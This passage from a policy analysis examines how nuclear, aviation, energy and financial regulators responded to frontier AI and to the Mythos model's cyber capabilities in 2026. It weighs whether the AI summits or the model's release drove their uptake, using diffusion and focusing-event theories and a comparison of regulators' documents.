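A month later, the NRC finished a review of its own regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification, according to the NRC's page on its outside work. The NRC is now writing a further paper with French and German partners on how regulators can use language processing themselves. They could use it, for example, to sort written reports of events at power plants, but experts would still make the judgements.

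RegLab is the closest thing to a practical test of the principles. In this project, regulators, operators and technology companies work through a hypothetical case together, and ONR, the NRC and the CNSC take part. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes the first case, an AI system that watches a plant's data for signs of trouble. Participants built a mock case for its safety, security and environmental protection. They concluded that where safety depends heavily on an AI system, its ability to explain its output is not enough. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they also wanted assurance about the quality of the data, independent layers of protection, and standards for verifying AI, which do not yet exist for nuclear plants.

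In November 2026 the NRC's page described all of this work as "super intelligence", the term the Comptroller of the Currency had used for bank AI a day before the page's latest update. The NRC applies the new name to some very simple software, such as a program that classifies event reports, and adopting it has not brought the agency closer to assessing frontier models.

### Europe's levels of aviation AI

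The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into three levels by how it shares work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, for instance by pointing out a runway to a pilot. Level 2 systems work with a person as a team and can take some decisions and actions under that person's direction. Level 3 systems are more autonomous, and a person at most supervises them.

The agency has also widened the range of techniques it covers. Supervised learning trains a system on labelled examples, unsupervised learning trains it to find patterns in unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning trains it by trial and reward.

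| Document | Techniques | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (2024) | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA's first rule proposal (November 2025) | Data-driven AI, including supervised and unsupervised learning | Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules | Explores Level 3 |
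| FAA roadmap (2024) | AI that is fixed after training and AI that keeps learning, with separate assurance for each | A gradual start with lower-risk aircraft |

The rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, comes from the part of the EU's AI Act about high-risk uses. Article 108 requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA wrote the proposal to supply the details. The Commission still oversees the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, which are closest to the summit agenda. Charlotte Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the agency also wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each branch of aviation.

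EASA's summary of the proposal doesn't mention an exclusion for general-purpose models. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the technical scope under the heading "From Machine Learning to Generative AI". The list of techniques also leaves open whether the proposal covers general-purpose models, because developers train language models on huge amounts of unlabelled text and then often use reinforcement learning.

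In practice, the agency's method would keep most such models out of critical tasks. An applicant has to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training data represent them. A company can do this for a camera that recognises runways in daylight, but could hardly do so for a model that another company trained on much of the internet.

### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's roadmap for AI safety depends on a distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI. Learned AI stays the same after training, so a manufacturer can assure its safety during design and validation. Learning AI systems keep changing while in use. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that they may adapt in ways that weaken "their original safety profile". Safety evidence collected before they entered service can therefore become invalid.

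This distinction does not exclude general-purpose models. A language model that nobody updates counts as learned AI, however many things it can do. But freezing the model does not solve its maker's problem of specifying and testing it.

The FAA wants to start using AI where mistakes do less damage. According to Urban Air Mobility News, it suggests gaining experience on experimental aircraft and small drones, without the assurance a passenger airline would need. It also tells the industry to treat AI as a tool and avoid describing it as a person, so that responsibility stays with the designer and developer. The Financial Stability Board reached a similar view two years later, when it dropped its comparison of AI agents with employees.

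Both aviation authorities are adapting certification to machine learning. Their published approaches cover AI installed in aircraft or air traffic systems, so they do not address the concern raised at Bletchley about what an attacker could do with a model.

### Ofgem borrows the summit's vocabulary

Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity in Great Britain, published the second edition of its AI guidance on 13 May 2026. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) states that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained". Ofgem nevertheless considers the existing regulatory framework appropriate, and offers good practice on governance, risk and staff skills without adding rules. In the new edition, it asks companies to be more open about how they use AI, because suppliers increasingly use it for customer service and pricing.

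Ofgem treats language models as black boxes, meaning that users cannot work out how the models produce their output. A false answer may look just like a true one, so a company may have to check answers against reliable data or ask an expert. It then has to decide whether it can tolerate the remaining uncertainty. For AI that controls equipment, Ofgem recommends safeguards around the AI much like those in the nuclear paper, which it cites. Without them, a battery controller that shuts down at the wrong moment could set off further failures across the network.

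The clearest trace of the summits in these three sectors is in the glossary of Ofgem's guidance. Ofgem defines frontier AI in the same terms as the Bletchley Declaration and cites the British government's discussion paper on frontier AI. About thirty of the glossary's roughly fifty definitions come from the interim version of an international scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. Elsewhere in the guidance, Ofgem lists the AI Security Institute among the sources on risk that it keeps under review.

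But the term "frontier AI" appears only in the glossary of Ofgem's guidance. Ofgem has barely taken what this report calls the first step of uptake, naming frontier AI, and has not analysed what such models mean for energy. The guidance is also aimed at AI developers, among many others, but Ofgem's power to fine companies up to 10 percent of their turnover covers breaches of energy and competition law. The guidance tells energy companies to seek assurance from developers through contracts, as bank supervisors tell banks to do.

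### North America's grid authority worries about demand

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit body that sets and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves those standards. In 2026, much of NERC's concern about AI was over how much electricity AI uses.

In May, NERC prepared a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, after data centres in Virginia and Texas abruptly went offline. Marshall (2026) reported in *AI Boom Sparks Rare Warning Of 'Significant Risks' To Grid* that NERC warned of "significant risks" that needed immediate action by the industry. Power stations' output has to match demand at every moment, and a large data centre can use as much power as a city. If several disconnect at once, the surplus power can push voltage and frequency out of their safe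 range, and other equipment may then disconnect to protect itself.

An attacker could cause such a disconnection deliberately. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues in *Speed for security bargain for AI data centers* that NERC has recognised the danger of cyber attacks on data centres and moved quickly, but not quickly enough for models such as Mythos. The institute was arguing for a particular policy, so its verdict on NERC's speed is not neutral. Even so, the danger differs from that in banking, because an attacker can destabilise the grid through one of its customers without touching a utility's computers.

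NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said in August that the organisation was working at a "record-setting pace" (Skibell, 2026, *For the electric grid watchdog, the AI era is about moving fast*). Cyber attacks were one of several pressures, along with data centres and extreme weather.

### The same software, different responses in 2026

In April, Power Magazine told energy executives that the consequences of Mythos for their sector were "immediate and serious". The British tests of the model included an attack on a simulated power plant.

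| Sector | Date in 2026 | Authority | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, United States | 7 April | Treasury and Federal Reserve | Private briefing for the heads of five large banks about Mythos |
| Finance, Australia | 30 April | Prudential supervisor | Letter warning of faster and larger attacks |
| Finance, Britain | 15 May | FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | Statement telling firms to find and repair flaws faster |
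| Finance, Britain | 19 November | FCA, PRA and Bank of England | Draft guidance on cyber resilience |
| Energy, Britain | 13 May | Ofgem | AI guidance with an appendix on cyber threats |
| Electricity, North America | May | NERC | Alert about data centres as a load on the grid |
| Electricity, United States | 3 September | Department of Energy | Account of an AI tool that helps utilities detect attacks |
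| Nuclear, international | By April | RegLab participants | Report on assuring AI used in plants |
| All critical sectors, Five Eyes countries | June | National cyber security agencies | Joint call for faster patching |
| All critical sectors, United States | 14 July | White House | Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws |

The two British documents from May make the best comparison, because the authorities published them two days apart. Ofgem wrote that AI was making existing attack tactics more numerous, sophisticated and effective. It told companies to include AI in their threat intelligence and to consider reviewing it more often. It did not name Mythos or ask for faster repairs, which were one of the financial authorities' main demands. Ofgem had been preparing its new edition since at least January, mainly to deal with transparency, which probably explains some of the difference.

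American utilities got more practical help from the government than from their sector's authorities, at least in public. According to S&P Global (2026), the White House wanted Gold Eagle to give defenders in government and industry a ranked list of threats and repairs, using frontier models such as Mythos. The US Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) describes a tool that helps utilities detect an attack and locate its source.

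There is little evidence outside finance. A web search for Mythos together with NERC and its Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which passes threat information to utilities, found no public statement about the model from either body. They may well have warned utilities privately, since E-ISAC sends much of its information only to members. The search did not cover FERC, sector-specific advice from the American, British and European cyber agencies, or cyber publications by the nuclear and aviation regulators, so the table is not evidence that those bodies did nothing.

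### Who is responsible for cyber security

A bank supervisor usually oversees a bank's finances, management and computer systems together, so it can question the chief executive about software patching. In some other sectors, responsibility is more divided. In the United States, the FAA certifies aircraft, while the Transportation Security Administration sets cyber security requirements for airlines and airports. In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem shares oversight of cyber security with the energy ministry. A regulator that shares responsibility for cyber security has less reason to publish its own warning, and may expect the national cyber agency to do so.

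Nuclear regulators don't fit this explanation. ONR regulates both safety and security at British sites, including cyber security, and the NRC has had cyber security rules for American reactors since 2009. If these regulators responded less publicly than bank supervisors, they had some other reason.

### How fast anyone can install a repair

Faster patching is often poor advice for industrial equipment. A bank can test a repair during the week and install it on Saturday night. An American reactor typically stops for refuelling only every 18 to 24 months, and some work has to wait until then. An airline cannot change the flight control software in its aircraft without approval. The approval process keeps untested AI models out of the cockpit, but it also delays repairs to known flaws.

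NERC's standards give utilities up to 35 days to assess a new patch for the systems they cover, then another 35 days to install it or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. That timetable looks slow if attackers can exploit a flaw within hours.

Operators of such equipment rely more on isolation. Many reactor protection systems have no connection to the internet, and some contain no software at all, so a model that is very good at attacking web browsers cannot reach them directly. Isolating this equipment does less to protect the company as a whole. In 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline for several days as a precaution. An energy company therefore has good reason to patch its billing system as quickly as a bank does, even if it has to patch its turbine controls later.

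### How concentrated each sector is

American officials could reach a large part of the banking system by talking to five people, but the United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, many of them small. In December 2025, E-ISAC's chief executive asked Congress to fund programmes that give smaller utilities access to threat intelligence (Ball (2025)). A letter telling such a utility to patch within hours would achieve little if its only IT employee were away.

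A concentrated industry does not always lead its regulator to respond publicly, however. A single company, EDF, runs every operating nuclear power station in Britain, so ONR can raise a new threat directly with its managers and has little need to publish a letter. Banks are also more tightly connected than power stations, and they depend on public confidence. If customers hear that one bank's payments have failed, they may withdraw money from another, so financial authorities have a stronger reason to show publicly that they are dealing with a threat.

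## How far the summits caused the uptake

Bank supervisors took up frontier AI after the summits, but not necessarily because of them. They might have acted similarly in April 2026 even if the Bletchley summit had never happened. Political scientists have a similar problem whenever many countries adopt similar policies within a few years. The countries may have influenced each other, given in to someone powerful, or responded separately to the same event. These explanations lead to different predictions about regulators, some of which can be checked against the public record.

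### Four ways in which policies spread

In their introduction to a set of studies on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) describe four ways in which one country's choices can affect another's: coercion, competition, learning and emulation (imitation). They contrast all four with the simpler possibility that each government decides on its own. That possibility matters a great deal here because governments facing a common shock, such as an AI model that can attack banks in any country, may make similar choices without looking at each other.

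Coercion means that a powerful country changes a weaker one's incentives or information until the weaker one adopts a policy it would otherwise have refused. To demonstrate coercion, a researcher has to identify the powerful party, show that it wanted the policy and find the means it used. The summits had no way to penalize anyone. British ministers could at least write to their regulators, but never asked them to assess frontier models.

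One episode better fits a softer version of coercion, in which a large country leaves others little choice just by acting alone. In June 2026 an American order cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models. The order did not require European authorities to do anything, but within four weeks the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) was calling for the EU to build its own capacity. The pressure came from American export policy rather than from a summit.

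Under competition, governments change their rules to win investment or exports, often because they fear losing them to a rival. The theory assumes that governments know who their rivals are and that a policy affects investment fairly soon. It usually predicts lighter rules. It helps explain why British ministers asked regulators about growth in 2026, and perhaps why so few authorities wrote new rules after Mythos, but it does not explain why supervisors told banks to spend more on repairing software.

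Learning occurs when new evidence changes what officials believe. In the spring of 2026, authorities called for faster patching within weeks of each other, before anyone knew whether banks would manage it, so they can't have learned from seeing each other's policies work. They did learn about the threat, partly from the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Simmons and colleagues distinguish between finding better means to an old goal and adopting a new goal. Supervisors mostly changed the means, since they still wanted resilient banks but now thought banks had to act much faster.

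Emulation means copying a policy because it looks proper or modern, without much regard to its results. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) describes a school of thought that traces ideas about which policies are proper back to expert communities and international organisations. On this view, regulators would repeat the summits' language whether or not they had any use for it. Ofgem comes closest to doing this, since it defines frontier AI but never uses the definition.

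In a later review of their project, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons reported strong support for competition and emulation as explanations, and doubted that governments could gather enough information for fully rational learning. These findings are a good reason to doubt any account in which regulators calmly weighed the evidence on frontier AI and then acted. But the policies they studied, such as privatisation, spread over about two decades. The response to Mythos spread in less than two months, which leaves much less time for fashions to form.

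### A sudden event

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). In Kingdon's account, problems, possible solutions and politics develop separately, and policy can change when the three briefly come together. A crisis can bring them together.

Birkland (2018) considers Kingdon's original idea too broad. His narrower definition comes from his research on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, published as *After Disaster*. He defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time.

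The announcement of Mythos meets most of this definition. It was sudden, and banks were an obvious community at risk. Andrew Bailey apparently heard the news when everyone else did, although some American officials knew earlier. Unlike an oil spill, however, the announcement did no damage, and published tests had already shown AI's cyber skills growing. DeLeo and colleagues distinguish focusing events from indicators, the figures that reveal a problem gradually. They argue that COVID-19 fits Birkland's definition badly because it developed slowly and experts had expected something like it. They add that indicators can work much like a focusing event when they accumulate quickly, which may be the best description of that spring.

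Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who study how political agendas change, hold that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes in bursts. If they are right, uptake would not have risen steadily after Bletchley. The dates in the Financial Stability Institute's paper by Crisanto and colleagues fit this prediction well:

| Date in 2026 | Days after the Mythos announcement | Authority |
|---|---|---|
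| 24 April | 17 | South African Reserve Bank; Japan's finance minister |
| 30 April | 23 | Australia's prudential supervisor |
| 1 May | 24 | Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision |
| 8 May | 31 | Australia's conduct supervisor |
| 12 May | 35 | Germany's financial supervisor |
| 15 May | 38 | Bank of England, FCA and Treasury |
| 21 May | 44 | New York's Department of Financial Services |
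| 2 June | 56 | Hong Kong Monetary Authority |

In the 29 months between Bletchley and Mythos, financial authorities published many surveys, reports and speeches on AI, but asked banks for very little specific to frontier models.

An event explains a sudden rise in attention better than it explains what officials do in response. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change the dominant issues on an agenda, and that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue afterwards. Anthropic talked about the danger more than its main competitor, OpenAI, did. Crisanto and colleagues cite a June 2026 press count that reportedly found Anthropic had used the word "risk" 336 times that year, compared with 30 times for OpenAI.

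DeLeo and colleagues also warn that single events often fail to change policy, and that many policies enacted after disasters do little more than fund existing programmes. The supervisors' response was similarly conservative, since it relied on existing controls. Kingdon's separate stream of solutions helps to explain how they could respond so quickly, because the remedy existed before this version of the problem. The British authorities already had operational resilience rules, and their joint statement referred firms to cyber resilience practices from October 2025.

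### Networks of officials

A third kind of explanation comes from the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter (1997), who argues in *The Real New World Order* that regulators increasingly deal with their foreign counterparts directly, without going through treaties or foreign ministries. Her main financial example is the Basel Committee, in which the central bankers of the leading financial powers agreed in 1988 on how much capital banks should hold. The committee's decisions were not formally binding, but its members carried them out at home.

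Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, explains why such networks can be effective. Officials can only persuade each other, but once persuaded, each has legal power at home. Governments that agree on something at a conference still have to work out how to implement it through domestic politics. The AI summits faced this difficulty because no sector regulator signed their texts. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), whose members include many of the officials who supervise banks, faces it less.

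If Slaughter is right, bank supervisors should have responded sooner and more uniformly than regulators with weaker international ties, and membership of financial networks should have mattered more than attendance at summits. South Africa is a small test of this, and it shows that early action did not require signing the Bletchley Declaration. The country did not sign, but it belongs to the Financial Stability Board, and its central bank wrote to the industry three weeks before the British authorities published their statement.

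The networks' own texts came rather late, however. The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors made their promises on 19 May, four days after the British statement, and Bailey's letter to the G20 followed at the end of August. If the networks spread the response, they did so mainly through conversations that left few traces, perhaps at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings in April.

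Slaughter also expects countries to move towards the dominant regulator's model. Yet several authorities responded to Mythos more formally than the Federal Reserve did. She allows for "informed divergence", in which officials know the dominant model and choose something else. That is realistic, but it makes her theory hard to refute, because both similar and different responses can support it.

### What ten documents name

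If the summits directly shaped what regulators did, regulators' documents should contain some trace of them. A small test is to search those documents for mentions of five things: the term "frontier AI", a summit, a safety institute, the International AI Safety Report, and a particular model or incident. The International AI Safety Report, produced under Yoshua Bengio, is the scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley.

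The test covers ten documents on AI by sector regulators or by bodies that work for them. One is from before Bletchley, three are from 2024 and six are from 2026. At least three had to come from outside finance, and each document's wording or date had to settle at least two of the five points. The test excludes the appendices of long papers. The sample is hand-picked and heavily British, so the totals do not show how regulators write in general. There is no finding on items that appear in neither column.

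| Date | Document | Names | Does not name |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bank of England and FCA, discussion paper DP5/22 | – | A summit, a safety institute or the International AI Safety Report (none existed) |
| April 2024 | Bank of England, letter to ministers | – | Frontier AI; a summit; the International AI Safety Report (not yet published) |
| April 2024 | FCA, AI Update | The 2023 summit | The International AI Safety Report (not yet published) |
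| September 2024 | Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, joint paper | – | Frontier AI; a summit |
| 2026 | MHRA, findings of the AI Airlock's second phase | – | Frontier AI; a summit; the AI Security Institute |
| 1 April 2026 | Bank of England and PRA, letter to ministers | Frontier AI; the AI Security Institute | Mythos (not yet announced) |
| 13 May 2026 | Ofgem, AI guidance | Frontier AI, in the glossary only; the AI Security Institute; the interim International AI Safety Report | Mythos |
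| 15 May 2026 | FCA, Bank of England and Treasury, joint statement | Frontier AI | A summit; a safety institute; the International AI Safety Report; any model or incident |
| July 2026 | ESRB, analytical note | Frontier AI; the AI Security Institute; Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber | A summit; the International AI Safety Report |
| September 2026 | Crisanto and colleagues, Financial Stability Institute paper | Frontier AI; the AI Security Institute; Mythos; the Hugging Face incident | A summit; the International AI Safety Report |

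In the test, the term frontier AI appears in five documents, all from April 2026 or later. The earliest is the Bank's letter of 1 April, six days before the Mythos announcement. Four documents mention a safety institute, but only one mentions a summit: the FCA's AI Update of 2024, in which the FCA asked nothing new of firms.

If a regulator's document doesn't mention a summit, that is only weak evidence that the summit had no influence. Regulators usually cite sources that give them legal authority or technical facts, and a summit declaration provides neither. A mention doesn't prove influence either, since an official may add one out of politeness.

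The definitions are more revealing. Crisanto and colleagues use nearly the Bletchley definition, and on what such models can do, they cite the British government's discussion paper for the summit. The ESRB keeps the term but narrows it to what financial authorities can use, defining frontier models as advanced general-purpose models "capable of materially affecting offensive or defensive cyber operations". A model that was superb at biology but poor at hacking could count as frontier AI under the Bletchley definition but not under the ESRB's.

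The International AI Safety Report has had even less influence. Ofgem drew on the interim version for its glossary, although the first full edition had been available since January 2025. The three financial documents published after Mythos understandably do not mention the report, since a periodic research review cannot describe a model released after it goes to press. A supervisor who wants to know what a new model can do this week needs a test result. The report is more useful for defining terms and summarising scientific disagreements, which is roughly how Ofgem used it.

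### Weighing the evidence

The AI Security Institute is the best evidence for the summits' influence. At Bletchley, developers promised to cooperate with its tests, and it published results on Mythos six days after the model was announced. The ESRB calls the institute's tests "official benchmarks" and uses them to show how fast models have improved. Models from the end of 2025 completed an average of 34 percent of a simulated attack that the newest models could finish. Without such tests, supervisors outside the small group with access to Mythos would have depended much more on what Anthropic and its partners chose to tell them.

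Still, the institute was only partly a product of the summits. Crisanto and colleagues trace it to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, six months before Bletchley, so Britain would probably have had a body of this kind without the summits. The summit most likely helped mainly by making it easier for the institute to get access to developers' models. The published results also came too late for the first warning, because American officials had briefed bank chiefs on the day of the announcement.

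The shared vocabulary is weak evidence that the summits caused the uptake, because developers and journalists also talk about frontier AI. Bayesian updating, the method that Simmons and colleagues describe for rational learning, shows why. Suppose the summits and the release of Mythos initially seem equally likely to have been the main cause. Suppose also that the probability of regulators using the term "frontier AI" is 90 percent if the summits were the main cause and 80 percent if Mythos was. Finding the term in their documents then raises the probability that the summits were the main cause from 50 to only about 53 percent.

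Timing is more informative. If a cluster of responses within eight weeks of one release were 10 percent likely under the summit explanation and 60 percent likely under the Mythos explanation, observing one would lower the probability of the summit explanation to about 16 percent. All these numbers are invented, and a reader may prefer others, but they illustrate that evidence does little to distinguish two explanations if it is likely under both.

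The summits' effect may have been slow, since 29 months is not a long time to build institutions and expertise. During that time, the FSB discussed misaligned AI in 2024, and the Bank of England studied AI-assisted attacks in 2025. But regulators had begun working on AI before Bletchley, with DP5/22 in Britain and the nuclear regulators' cooperation in March 2022, and a slow effect of the summits would be hard to tell apart from the continuation of that work. British ministers also asked less about risk in their letters of January 2026 than in those of 2024, whereas growing summit influence should have led them to ask more.

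The American case is the hardest to explain by the summits. President Trump's government had dropped Biden's AI order and had not signed the Paris statement, yet it joined the Federal Reserve in giving the first warning. Some expertise from the Biden years may have survived in the agencies, but a more direct explanation is that Anthropic had worked with the federal government before announcing the model.

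On this evidence, Mythos largely determined when financial authorities acted. Their existing rules probably shaped most of what they asked for, and their networks may have helped the response to spread. The summits somewhat improved the information the authorities had, which is a much smaller effect than causing the uptake.

### Capacity that an event put to use

On an intermediate view, the summits deserve more credit. They may have helped to create a testing institute, a common term and some habits of cooperation with developers, but none of these changed what regulators did until an event gave them a reason to use it. This fits Kingdon's account, in which solutions often exist before the crisis that brings them into use. The best evidence for this view is the Bank's letter of 1 April, which shows that the Bank was working with the institute on frontier AI agents before the Mythos announcement.

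The view would also explain why the medical device regulators did not take up the danger of models helping with biological weapons, even though the institute tests for that too. Testing capacity without a striking event apparently produced little uptake. But that danger also lies outside device regulators' mandate, so the lack of a striking event may not be the only reason.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comes close to a natural experiment. The model matched Mythos on the institute's short tasks and was open to the public, which arguably made it the more urgent problem for banks. If test results had driven the response, GPT-5.5 should have caused at least as much alarm. Yet Crisanto and colleagues list the authorities' measures as responses to Mythos. This suggests that the release of Mythos mattered more than the test results, but the two models came out only 16 days apart, so some of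 the alarm about Mythos may have been about both.

Other evidence could separate the explanations better:

- **Supervisors' internal papers from April 2026.** If drafts of their letters relied on the institute's results or on advice from its staff, capacity mattered. If officials worked mainly from press reports and Anthropic's own claims, the event would have been enough. Frequent calls to other central banks would support Slaughter.
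- **Differences between countries.** Authorities with close ties to a safety institute should have made more specific demands, such as repair deadlines or attack scenarios based on test results. South Africa's early letter shows that such ties are a poor predictor of speed, but it leaves open whether they improved the content.
- **What supervisors do in a quiet year.** Attention to a focusing event tends to fade. If the Bank of England goes ahead with frontier AI threats in its 2027 stress test without another incident in the meantime, and uses the institute's latest results to set the scenario, the case for lasting capacity will be much stronger.
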